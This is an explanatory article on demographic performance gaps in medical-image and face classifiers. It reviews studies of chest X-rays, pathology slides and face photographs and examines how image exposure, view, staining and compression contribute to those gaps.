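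Shen and colleagues used a system that describes differences between sets of images to compare X-rays that a race classifier had confidently labelled White with those it had confidently labelled Asian. The system mostly described medical devices and differences in how normal the lungs looked, not anatomy, and they conclude that the classifier relies largely on non-biological cues. This is only weak evidence, because the classifier may not use the differences that the system found. The system may also overlook grain or compression, because it uses models trained on medical images and reports, and radiologists rarely describe these features.

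### A worked audit

In an invented example, an auditor tests a classifier on 600 ill people from each of two groups. The classifier misses 18% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 12 percentage points. The auditor suspects that exposure causes the gap and divides the images into normally exposed and dark ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 480 | 200 |
| Ill people missed in normal images | 72 (15%) | 40 (20%) |
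| Dark images | 120 | 400 |
| Ill people missed in dark images | 36 (30%) | 140 (35%) |
| All ill people missed | 108 (18%) | 180 (30%) |

If group B had the same share of dark images as group A, its FNR would be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 35% = 23%, and the gap would be 5 points. The difference in exposure therefore accounts statistically for 7 of the 12 points. Darkness does not necessarily cause those 7 points, because the dark images may come from portable machines and from patients whose other lung disease hides the fluid.

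To separate these explanations, the auditor brightens the dark images to the normal level and runs the classifier again. Suppose the FNR on these images falls by 9 points in each group, from 30% to 21% in A and from 35% to 26% in B. The overall FNRs become 16.2% and 24%, and the gap narrows to 7.8 points. If the brightened images look natural to radiologists, the auditor can conclude that the classifier's response to brightness causes about 4.2 points of the original gap. The other 2.8 points associated with exposure might come from illness, the machine's grain, or detail that the dark images didn't record and brightening can't restore.

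The 5-point gap left after matching might come from a cue that the auditor has not examined, from differences in exposure within the "dark" category, or from fluid that is harder to see in group B. It might also be chance, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 10.5 points. The remaining gap is therefore not evidence that the classifier itself is biased against group B. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true remaining gap of 5 points, the auditor would need about 1,460 ill people per group instead of 600.

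## What have studies of medical images found?

Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays, because a few American hospitals have published hundreds of thousands of them with diagnoses and, for many patients, self-reported race. Researchers first found that classifiers trained on these images missed more illness in some groups, and then that networks could recognise a patient's race from the same images. Much of the later work is about whether classifiers miss more illness in those groups because they recognise race, and how much X-ray settings contribute to both.

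### Ill patients labelled healthy

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained a standard CNN on each of three public collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) research hospital. They also trained it on all three together, a total of 707,626 images of 129,819 patients. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Besides the diseases, the network learned to predict "no finding", a label that is positive when none of the listed diseases is.

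For the "no finding" label, a positive means healthy, so a false positive is an ill patient whom the classifier calls healthy. If 200 patients in a group have at least one disease and the classifier outputs "no finding" for 50 of them, the group's FPR on "no finding" is 25%. For a classifier that detects a disease, the same mistake would count towards the FNR. The researchers focused on this error because a hospital might use such a classifier to decide whom doctors see first, and an ill patient labelled healthy may wait. A patient given the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor who can correct it.

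In MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rate for "no finding", meaning the share of ill patients labelled healthy, was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It was usually higher still for patients in two of these groups. Healthy patients in these groups were less often labelled ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random mistakes would have raised both error rates, so the classifier must lean towards "healthy" for these patients. This rules out random mistakes, but the cause of the lean can't be identified from these error rates. The study used one threshold for everyone, so anything that shifted a group's scores towards "no finding" would have produced the same pattern.

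Some of the groups that did badly on the FPR did better on the false discovery rate, the share of "no finding" results that are wrong. This rate tended to be lower for women than for men and for younger people than for older ones. The age difference arises because fewer young people are ill. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young people and 600 of 1,000 older people are ill, and the classifier calls 30% of the ill young people healthy but only 15% of the ill older ones. If it also calls 75% of the healthy young people and 60% of the healthy older ones healthy, then 30 of the 705 young people it calls healthy are ill (4%), compared with 90 of the 330 older people (27%). A young person's "no finding" result is therefore much more reliable, even though the classifier is twice as likely to miss illness in a young person who has it.

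The NIH collection was an exception, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80. The researchers suggest this may be because the oldest group was small and the hospital admits only patients who have an illness under study. The results on race also come from a selected population, because MIMIC-CXR records race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care.

### Recognising race from an X-ray

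In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race directly, a task radiologists generally consider almost impossible.

| Images | AUROC, same source as training | AUROC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | not tested |

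The researchers then tested possible explanations, such as body-mass index, by training simple models on those factors alone. If a network recognised race only by estimating a patient's weight from the image, it could not do better than a model given the patient's actual body-mass index.

| Information given to the model | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
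| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 (MIMIC-CXR), 0.57 (CheXpert) |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |

None performed nearly as well as the networks that used the images. Bone density was another possible explanation, because it differs on average between Black and White Americans. When Gichoya and colleagues clipped the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was still 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.94 on CheXpert.

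Networks could still predict race from degraded images. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels, and predictions were better than chance even at 4 × 4 pixels. The AUROC was 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. Networks also kept much of their accuracy on images reduced to high frequencies, which the radiologists on the team could no longer identify as X-rays. In most cases, networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole.

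The information about race is therefore spread across the image and across spatial frequencies. Exposure or processing software would leave such a trace, but differences in body composition might too. Networks trained on images from a single type of machine or a single hospital site also recognised race well, so differences between scanners are an unlikely explanation. But one machine can still take images in different views and at different exposures. Gichoya and colleagues assumed that MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert patients went through the same imaging process whatever their race. They also concluded that classifiers appear to use their ability to recognise race, but the experiments don't establish this, because a network can encode race without using it in its predictions.

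Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, removed the anatomy from 298,827 X-rays by keeping only the percentage of pixels in each of 255 shades of grey. From these percentages, a model based on decision trees separated Black patients from all others with an AUROC of 0.77, the best of many results. On MIMIC-CXR alone, the best AUROC for separating Black from White patients was about 0.62.

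On average, Black patients' images had more pixels in the dark range that includes background, soft tissue and parts of the lung, and fewer in the bright range that includes bone. These counts can depend on the patient's build as well as the machine's settings. Burns and colleagues tried to separate the two by keeping only images from one model of machine, at one tube voltage and within a narrow range of exposures. Networks given whole images still recognised race with an AUROC of 0.99, so differences in voltage and exposure are not necessary for recognition. Fixing the voltage improved predictions based on pixel counts, but fixing both voltage and exposure lowered their AUROC to 0.40, which is worse than guessing and probably due more to the training than to the patients.

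### Do X-ray settings link race to missed illness?

Lotter (2024) brought the two lines of research together in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, and found that correcting for X-ray settings narrowed the gap in missed illness. Sutariya and Petersen cite this paper as evidence that the view is a major contributor to race recognition, so they left side-view images out of their own experiments. Shen and colleagues write that the way technicians take the images makes patients of some races look less abnormal, so a network can learn a shortcut and overlook disease.

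The make-up of the datasets could explain this. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of Black patients' images are labelled "no finding" and 16% show an effusion, compared with 29% and 27% of White patients' images. Black patients are also a few years younger on average. Younger and healthier patients are more often able to stand, so Black patients in this dataset probably have a larger share of standing (PA) images. A classifier that has learned to associate the standing view with health would then be more likely to predict "no finding" for Black patients, including those who are ill.

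Lotter's remedy was a calibration that uses no demographic data. Such a correction can narrow a racial gap in the same way as the separate threshold for dark pictures described earlier. If a classifier gives standing images lower disease scores, and a larger share of ill Black patients than ill White patients have standing images, lowering the threshold for all standing images helps Black patients more. The hospital needs to know only the view of each image.

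The correction causes more false alarms among healthy people with standing images. If people who can stand really are ill less often, the total number of mistakes may also rise, because the classifier had used the view as a rough guide to how likely illness was. The correction also can't remove a racial gap among patients imaged in the same view.

Image acquisition settings affect AI and radiologists differently. *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which Lotter's group examined 28,278 screening mammograms. For each one-standard-deviation increase in X-ray exposure, the AI's specificity fell by 4.5%, while the radiologists' did not change significantly. Stronger breast compression lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3% but had no significant effect on the AI's. A radiologist checking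 the AI's results may therefore not notice that an image is of a kind the AI handles badly. The article gives no results by patient group, so it supports only the first half of the argument, that settings change error rates.

The direction of the racial gap also varies between studies. Shen and colleagues report that a network they fine-tuned underdiagnosed Asian patients relative to White patients. Glocker and colleagues had found the opposite in MIMIC-CXR, where a classifier wrongly labeled 17% of ill Asian patients as healthy, compared with 19% of ill White patients. Differences in who the patients were and how technicians imaged them explain such reversals more easily than a fixed property of each group's anatomy does.

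### How much of the gap is in the data?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the 2021 study's design could not show whether the classifiers were biased. They first pointed out that the groups differ in age and illness. In CheXpert, 7% of White women and 9% of Black women over 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 15% and 21% of those under 40. Using one threshold for everyone is then likely to produce different error rates across groups, even if the signs of disease mean the same thing in each.

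They also object that the test images came from the same biased source as the training images. If doctors had overlooked disease in one group, a classifier that copied their omissions would show no gap, while one that found the overlooked disease would seem to overdiagnose that group. The 2021 study instead measured underdiagnosis. Overlooked disease can explain that gap only if the classifier went further than the doctors did, for example by leaning towards "no finding" for everyone who resembled the neglected group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that the classifiers amplified an existing bias, but they could not separate this from differences in age and illness with their data. The labels were also unreliable. CheXpert's makers compared the software's "no finding" labels with radiologists' judgments and found an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of only 0.76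 out of a maximum of 1.

Bernhardt and colleagues explain that the remedy for a gap depends on its cause. Resampling, reweighting or new thresholds can correct a gap that comes from age or prevalence. If the gap arose because doctors overlooked disease, the only reliable remedy may be to have experts label the images again.

The resampling experiment by Glocker and colleagues supports part of this reply. Balancing the test set removed most or all of the "no finding" gap, but not the gap for effusion in CheXpert. An FPR does not depend on how common the label is, so balancing the prevalence of "no finding" would not by itself change the rate. The gap probably narrowed because age was balanced or because the sample included different ill patients.

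Glocker and colleagues also swapped the training sets. A classifier trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR called 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill White patients healthy, the same rates as a classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR. They infer that the gap comes from the make-up of the test set, not the classifier. But both hospitals probably use portable machines for their sickest patients, so both classifiers could have learned the same shortcut of associating portable images with illness. The gap would then appear wherever one group had more standing images.

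Another of their experiments suggests that recognising race can widen the gap in sensitivity between groups. They trained a network to predict race and sex as well as disease, which made it represent both strongly. On MIMIC-CXR, its sensitivity for effusion was 86% for White patients and 74% for Black patients, a gap of 12 points, compared with 5 points for the ordinary classifier. The AUROC for each group did not change, so the network ranked patients within each group as well as before, but the two groups' scores had shifted relative to each other. On CheXpert the gap grew by only 2 points.

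*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models and included the X-ray view among the factors it matched. In MIMIC-CXR, none of the models had a significant racial difference in AUROC, but 107 had a significant racial difference in false positive rate (FPR), as did 54 in CheXpert. When the researchers compared patients only within the same hospital, the typical difference in FPR was 9.2 points, while chance alone would have produced about 3.5.

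| Patients compared within the same | Models with a significant racial difference in FPR (of 117) |
|---|---|
| Hospital | 114 |
| Hospital and view | 102 |
| Hospital and age band | 103 |
| Hospital, view and age band | 88 |

View and age therefore don't account for the whole difference in most models. The decline from 114 to 88 could mean that they explain some of it, or only that dividing patients more finely leaves fewer in each comparison, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The same problem weakens the AUROC result. With all three factors matched, a racial difference had to reach about 0.14 to count as significant, so smaller but important differences in ranking could have been missed.

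In these studies, most of the racial gap comes from where each group's scores fall relative to a shared threshold, rather than from how well classifiers rank patients within each group. Effusion is an exception because, in CheXpert, the classifier also ranked Black patients slightly less well than White patients after resampling (AUROC 0.85 vs. 0.87).

### Foundation models

A foundation model is a network trained on a very large collection of data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Its training data are more varied than any one hospital's, which might narrow the gaps. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, tested one trained first on everyday photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Users could send it an image and receive its internal features, but could not change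 the model.

The researchers compared the foundation model's features with those of an ordinary classifier trained on CheXpert. They reduced each set of features to its main directions of variation and selected the three that best captured disease. Along each of these, they tested whether the distributions differed between men and women and between each pair of racial groups. Ten of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference for the foundation model, and four did for the ordinary classifier.

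These differences accompanied less even performance across groups. The researchers trained three small classifiers on the foundation model's features and measured sensitivity minus false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing. For effusion, the classifiers scored 10.7 to 11.6% lower on Black patients than their averages over all groups. For "no finding", they scored 6.8 to 7.8% lower on women than their averages. The test set was balanced for race, age and disease, so differences in those factors cannot easily explain the gaps. The ordinary classifier had smaller gaps and better results overall.

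The comparison doesn't show that large-scale pretraining causes bias. The ordinary classifier could adjust all its layers to CheXpert, while the classifiers built on the foundation model used fixed features. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. They also could not trace the cause, because the foundation model's developers had published little about its training images, most of which came from India.

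*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied CheXzero, a model trained to match X-rays to the text of their reports. To diagnose pneumonia, CheXzero compares an image with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and chooses the closer match. It was not trained on disease labels, so it might have avoided some of their bias, although the labels and the reports come from the same doctors.

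On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings. However, its rates of missed diagnoses differed more between men and women, old and young, and Black and White patients than the radiologists' rates did. Race could also be predicted from the model's features, with an AUROC of 0.78 for Black patients, while three radiologists did only slightly better than guessing at identifying race.

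The p-values overstate the certainty of the comparison with radiologists. Only about 5% of CheXpert images are of Black patients, so a test set with the same mix would have about 36, and even fewer with any given finding. The p-values, which go as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, probably come from comparing 1,000 resampled versions of each gap, in which case they reflect the number of resamples rather than the number of patients.

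Small samples also affect the results from a Spanish collection. Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings in it and reported a gap in false-negative rate (FNR) between men and women of more than 5 points for 31 of them. The largest gap, 24.1 points, was for multiple nodules, with 102 images and a reported confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0. If half the images were of women, the interval should extend roughly 18 points in each direction. With 102 images and a true FNR of 30% in both sexes, the measured gap would exceed 5 points more than half the time. The age gaps were much larger, exceeding 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings, and chance is less likely to explain most of those.

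Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with an ordinary classifier of similar accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps on images from the hospital whose reports it had learned from, but the ordinary classifier generally had smaller gaps on four collections from elsewhere. Learning from reports instead of labels therefore did not remove the gaps or consistently widen them. An ordinary classifier's gaps can also widen on images from a different hospital. For Sutariya and Petersen's baseline model, the average difference in AUROC between racial groups was 0.033 on MIMIC-CXR, the dataset they trained it on, and 0.078 on CheXpert.

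### Tissue slides and the hospital's signature

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin slices of tissue stained with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. Laboratories differ in how they preserve the tissue, how long they stain it and which scanner they use, so a slide can carry a recognisable trace of the hospital that made it. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) studied this trace in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of more than 20,000 slides from many hospitals. Many researchers train classifiers on this archive.

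For six types of cancer, a network identified which hospital had submitted a slide, with an AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998. A model given only the patients' clinical details, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623. Differences between the hospitals' patients are therefore unlikely to explain the network's performance, which must depend mostly on the slides themselves.

Laboratories often try to remove such traces by colour normalisation, which adjusts every slide to a similar range of colours. After normalisation, the network still identified the hospital with an average AUROC above 0.85 for every cancer and every normalisation method. Normalisation changes the average and spread of the colours, but hospitals also differ in texture, which is how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related. Texture still differed more between hospitals than any of the colour statistics did. Removing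 these texture differences would be risky because texture also carries information about the tumour.

Howard and colleagues confirmed that normalisation does not fully remove staining differences. They took slides from 69 patients at a single hospital and artificially altered the staining of 23 of them. A network identified the altered slides perfectly before normalisation, and its AUROC was still at least 0.934 afterwards.

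A network that recognises the hospital can use it to predict anything that varies between hospitals. Patients' ancestry varies because hospitals serve different neighbourhoods, and in this archive tumour stage also varied between hospitals for all six cancers. Suppose one hospital's patients are mostly of African ancestry and have worse survival because treatment starts late. A classifier that predicts survival can learn to treat that hospital's staining as a sign of a poor outcome. It would be too pessimistic about a patient whose slide happened to have similar staining, and too optimistic about a patient with the same delays whose slide came from a laboratory with different staining.

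The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer set where most patients had African ancestry. Classifiers trained on other slides from that hospital wrongly assigned African ancestry to its European patients more often than classifiers trained without them. The test illustrates the mechanism, but it included only three patients of European ancestry, too few to measure the size of the effect.

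The usual way of testing a classifier hides this problem. In threefold cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into three parts, train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. Slides from one hospital usually end up in both training and test data, so recognising the hospital helps the classifier on the test. Howard and colleagues instead put all of a hospital's patients into the same part. Doing this at random could leave one part with nearly all the patients who have a given mutation, so they used an optimisation method to find the division that kept the proportions most even. The parts were perfectly balanced for 32 of the 58 features they tried to predict and clearly uneven for seven, all in colorectal cancer.

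Separating the hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average over the 58 features. Of the 56 features that seemed predictable under ordinary cross-validation, 20 no longer were. The table gives some of the larger changes.

| Feature predicted from the slide | AUROC, hospitals mixed | AUROC, hospitals separated |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, squamous lung cancer | 0.789 | 0.504 |
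| Ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |

In breast and squamous lung cancer, the network had apparently inferred ancestry from the hospital alone, while in colorectal cancer some signal remained. Accuracy changed little for features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade in kidney cancer. Part of the fall in accuracy for some mutations may be due to chance, because few patients had them. Colour normalisation reduced the share of predictable features lost when the hospitals were separated, from 35.7% without it to 17.5% with the best method.

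Separating hospitals gives a more realistic estimate of accuracy at a new hospital, but it doesn't change what a classifier learns. A final version trained on all the slides may still rely on staining. The method can also make a real biological link look false if the link occurs at only one hospital. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how much each outcome varies between hospitals and, when the variation is large, test a classifier at individual hospitals before using it.

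## What have studies of photographs of people found?

In a photograph of a face, skin tone and exposure affect the same pixel values. A classifier that does badly on dark-skinned people may be failing on dark skin, on dark pictures, or on something else that these people or their pictures have in common. Much of the research on this question uses gender classifiers, which label a face male or female. Errors on this task are easy to count, but several of the researchers object to it because the two labels leave some people out.

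### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, in April and May 2017. About 80% or more of the people in two existing test sets had lighter skin, so the researchers built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a Fitzpatrick skin type from the photograph. The researchers then grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, to reduce the effect of ratings that were one step off. The table shows the error rates.

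| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The paper defines these rates as one minus precision, but its other figures only fit if the rates are the share of each group that the classifier mislabelled. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people and accounted for 61 to 72% of the errors, depending on the classifier. Face++ did equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, so darker skin did not always go with more errors.

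These figures are out of date because all three companies updated their classifiers within a year to address some of the problems, according to *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021).

Picture quality could also have explained these results, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and included people with lighter and darker skin. The classifiers mislabelled 23.8% to 36.0% of the darker-skinned women in this subset and none of the lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but if their true error rate had been 24%, the chance of seeing no errors would have been less than one in a thousand.

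Differences in image quality between countries therefore can't explain the whole gap. Differences within a country still might. The paper notes that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better, so the same camera and lights could record less detail in darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru also wrote that darker skin "alone may not be fully responsible", because it may go together with face shapes or styles of hair and make-up that were rare in the training data.

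### Changing only the skin tone

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested this directly in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* by editing portraits. Most of the researchers worked at IBM, whose classifier was one of the three. They collected 1,204 portraits from the same parliaments and ran them through the August 2018 version of IBM's classifier, which mislabelled 17.5% of the darker-skinned women and 1.5% of the lighter-skinned women.

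The researchers split each pixel into luminance (brightness) and two colour values. Among skin pixels, the colour values barely differed between light and dark people, so changing the luminance was enough to change the apparent skin tone. They did this in two ways. The simple method shifts the picture's luminance by the difference between a target and the most common luminance among the person's skin pixels. The slower method, called optimal transport, changes the picture as little as possible while making the distribution of luminance in the skin match another person's. Its results looked more natural, but it took up to a minute per picture, so they used only ten target tones.

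| Edit | Group | Scores that moved by no more than 0.1 (scale 0 to 1) | Women whose label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighten, simple method | 212 darker-skinned women | 86.6% | 5 became correct |
| Lighten, optimal transport | 212 darker-skinned women | 76.6% | 9 became correct |
| Darken, simple method | 296 lighter-skinned women | 96.3% | 0 became wrong |
| Darken, optimal transport | 296 lighter-skinned women | 92.1% | 2 became wrong |

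Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. That fits the results for the lighter-skinned women well, but it is a little too strong for the darker-skinned ones. The classifier mislabelled about 37 of the 212 darker-skinned women (17.5%), so lightening corrected between an eighth and a quarter of the errors. If lightening caused no new errors, the nine corrections would close about 4 points of the 16-point gap between the two groups of women. Most of the gap must still come from something else.

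The experiment has other limits. It covers only one commercial classifier, because the other two companies did not provide scores, and it uses only well-lit, high-resolution portraits. The published formula for the simple method shifts the luminance of the whole picture, so the method tests exposure as much as skin tone. Brightening a finished picture can't restore detail that the camera failed to record, so the experiment can detect shifts in scores but not the effects of missing detail.

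The researchers then compared accuracy by hair length. IBM's classifier correctly labeled 75% of the darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair, compared with 90% and 99.5% of the lighter-skinned women. In these portraits, 72% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women. If the darker-skinned women had had the same mix of hair lengths as the lighter-skinned women, the classifier's accuracy on them would have risen from about 80% to 84%. Hair length therefore statistically accounts for roughly 4 points of the 15-point accuracy gap between the groups.

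To remove hair altogether, Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the pictures to the face and trained new classifiers on them. One of these still mislabelled 34% of the darker-skinned women and 19% of the lighter-skinned women. Another, with better features, mislabelled about 18% and 2%. So a gap can arise without hair, although IBM's own classifier may still have used hair.

Finally, they trained a classifier on CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs, and searched for the smallest part of each face that was enough to produce its answer. For women, this was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up, and for men it was the nose and forehead. Lipstick is a semantic cue because it is part of what a picture shows, but it is still a shortcut for predicting sex. The researchers suggest that differences in the shape of lips, eyes and cheeks between ethnic groups cause the gap. They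 did not test this by editing these features, so it is still a hypothesis.

### Lighting and noise

The parliamentary portraits were all fairly good photographs, but Dooley and colleagues studied damaged ones. They damaged each of 66,662 photographs from four collections in 15 ways, including blur, noise, artificial snow and compression, at five levels of severity. In May 2021, they sent all five million pictures to the face detectors of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which find faces but do not identify or classify them. They counted an error whenever a detector found a different number of faces in the damaged picture than in the original.

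One of the collections includes ratings of skin type and lighting.

| People in the photographs | Errors on damaged pictures |
|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 8.5% |
| Darker skin | 9.7% |
| Women | 8.9% |
| Men | 9.6% |
| Bright surroundings | 7.8% |
| Dim surroundings | 12.5% |

Lighting therefore made a difference of 4.7 points, and skin type a difference of 1.2. The gap between skin types was slightly narrower in dim light, though one might expect it to be wider. The odds of an error were 1.09 times as high for darker skin in bright light and 1.03 times as high in dim light. Both ratios are smaller than the overall one, which is about 1.16 when calculated from the percentages in the table. One possible reason is that darker-skinned people in this collection appeared in dim surroundings more often, so lighting accounts for some of the overall skin-type gap. The researchers' regressions also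 included age and gender, which could explain some of the difference between the ratios.

If dim pictures were 20 percentage points more common in one group, the 4.7-point effect of dim light would add less than one point to the gap. The effect might be larger in other tasks. On the same collection, Amazon's gender classifier mislabelled 9.1% of the original pictures and 21.6% of the damaged ones. Dooley and colleagues did not test causes. They damaged the pictures artificially and equally often in every group, so their results show which groups are more vulnerable to poor pictures but not how often each group has them.

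### Fine detail and the size of a filter

Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, so a classifier that relies on fine detail more for one group than another could lose accuracy unevenly. Liang, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) looked for such a difference in *Linking convolutional kernel size to generalization bias in face analysis CNNs*. The first layer of a CNN slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture. A small filter responds to a wide range of spatial frequencies, including very high ones, while a larger filter can respond to a narrower range. They trained the same gender classifier with first-layer filters from 3 × 3 to 11 × 11 pixels, three times for each size, and changed nothing else. One of their two training sets, FairFace, has roughly equal numbers of people from seven racial groups.

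For each test photograph, the researchers calculated the smallest change that would flip the classifier's answer, and used the frequencies in that change as a sign of which frequencies the classifier relied on. As the filters grew, these changes shifted towards low frequencies in every group. At each filter size, the changes contained less high-frequency energy for Black faces than for other racial groups, and less for men than for women, though these differences shrank with larger filters. It also took a smaller change to flip the answer for Black faces than for other racial groups.

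On ordinary test photographs, accuracy did not vary significantly with filter size, so an auditor using only those photographs would not have noticed that filter size mattered. Liang and colleagues found differences when they amplified one band of frequencies in the test photographs 16-fold. When they amplified low frequencies, the effect of filter size on errors differed significantly between Black faces and the other groups. This difference shrank at higher frequencies.

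The design supports a causal conclusion about filter size, because nothing else changed between the networks. The effect's practical importance is less clear, because the alterations don't correspond to any real phenomenon, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest testing fog, motion blur and camera noise next. They also trained the networks to predict both race and gender, which may have enlarged the differences between groups. A network that Glocker and colleagues trained to predict both race and disease had a larger racial gap than an ordinary one on the same X-rays.

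### Compression and blur

An experiment on a different task found that blur did more harm to Black faces, although it should do less if classifiers rely less on fine detail in those faces. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) tested nine neural compression systems on faces of 64 × 64 pixels. In neural compression, one network reduces a picture to a short string of bits and another rebuilds it. The lowest setting used about 0.02 bits per pixel, or roughly ten bytes for a whole face, so the rebuilding network had to fill in most of the face from what it learned in training.

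Standard measures of image quality, which compare the rebuilt picture with the original, were nearly the same for African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. The researchers then used classifiers to label physical traits such as skin type and eye shape in the rebuilt pictures. As the number of bits fell, accuracy for skin type dropped sharply for African faces, because many dark faces came out lighter, and stayed fairly stable for the others. Accuracy for eye shape fell most for Asian faces. The systems based on diffusion, a technique common in image generators, were worst for skin type and best for eye shape, while the one based on a generative adversarial network was best for skin type and worst for eye shape.

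A rebuilt face may get the wrong skin-type label because the compressor changed the skin or because the classifier misread skin that was still dark. Qiu and colleagues separated these causes in three steps.

People labeled the skin type in original pictures and in pictures rebuilt after compression. Their accuracy on African faces fell by 32% at the compressor's lowest setting, so compression had changed the faces. The classifier's accuracy fell further, which suggested that the classifier added errors of its own.

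Second, they changed the compressor's training data. Training only on African faces did not remove the problem, perhaps because most of those faces had the second-darkest skin type and the compressor learned to reproduce that type. Training only on faces with the darkest type, type 6, preserved skin colour much better, but the classifier still labelled 30% of type 6 faces as type 3.

Third, they blurred the original photographs without compressing them. The blur led the classifier to give more than 30% of African faces a skin type that is rare among them, often type 3. This happened to no more than 6% of faces in the other groups. Blur hardly changes the average brightness of skin, and a slight lightening would turn type 6 into type 5, not type 3. The classifier had therefore probably learned to associate blur with a particular skin type, which would make this a shifted score rather than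 lost signal.

Comparison with people gives only a rough estimate of how much of the error comes from the compressor. A person who recognises a face as African may guess that the skin was dark even if the compressor has lightened it, so human labels would understate the compressor's share. The blur test doesn't have this problem. Its result also matters for audits, because software that estimates skin tone from blurred photographs could put the darkest-skinned people in the wrong group.

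Compressing a face to ten bytes is an extreme case, meant for settings such as underwater or space communication. For ordinary compression, Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier study, which found that JPEG reduced face recognition accuracy most for people with darker skin, wide noses, curly hair or monolid eyes.

### Three colour values

Cues outside a person can also reveal the person's group. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers to predict whether annotators had labelled the person in a picture male or female, then removed more and more of the picture. The pictures came from COCO and OpenImages, two widely used collections of everyday photographs.

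| What the classifier received | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.934 | 0.812 |
| Picture with a rectangle covering the person | 0.708 | 0.630 |
| Average red, green and blue of the picture | 0.580 | 0.591 |

These three numbers were enough to predict the gender label slightly better than guessing. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many pictures labelled male show grassy sports fields, while many labelled female are close-ups of people with lighter skin. When they shrank COCO pictures to 28 × 28 pixels, the AUROC was 0.619 in colour and 0.519 in grey, so most of the gender signal left at that size came from colour. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each COCO picture reached 0.754.

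Some developers try to prevent gender bias by training a network to hide the parts of an image that reveal a person's sex. Meister and colleagues applied one such method to COCO and found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed were background, including objects that a classifier might need to recognise.

This percentage understates how selectively the method targeted people, because the background is much larger than the person. The method removed about 20% of the background. If people fill about 15% of a picture, as the average sizes in the paper suggest, it also removed roughly a third of the person. It could not hide people's sex without also removing a substantial part of the scene.

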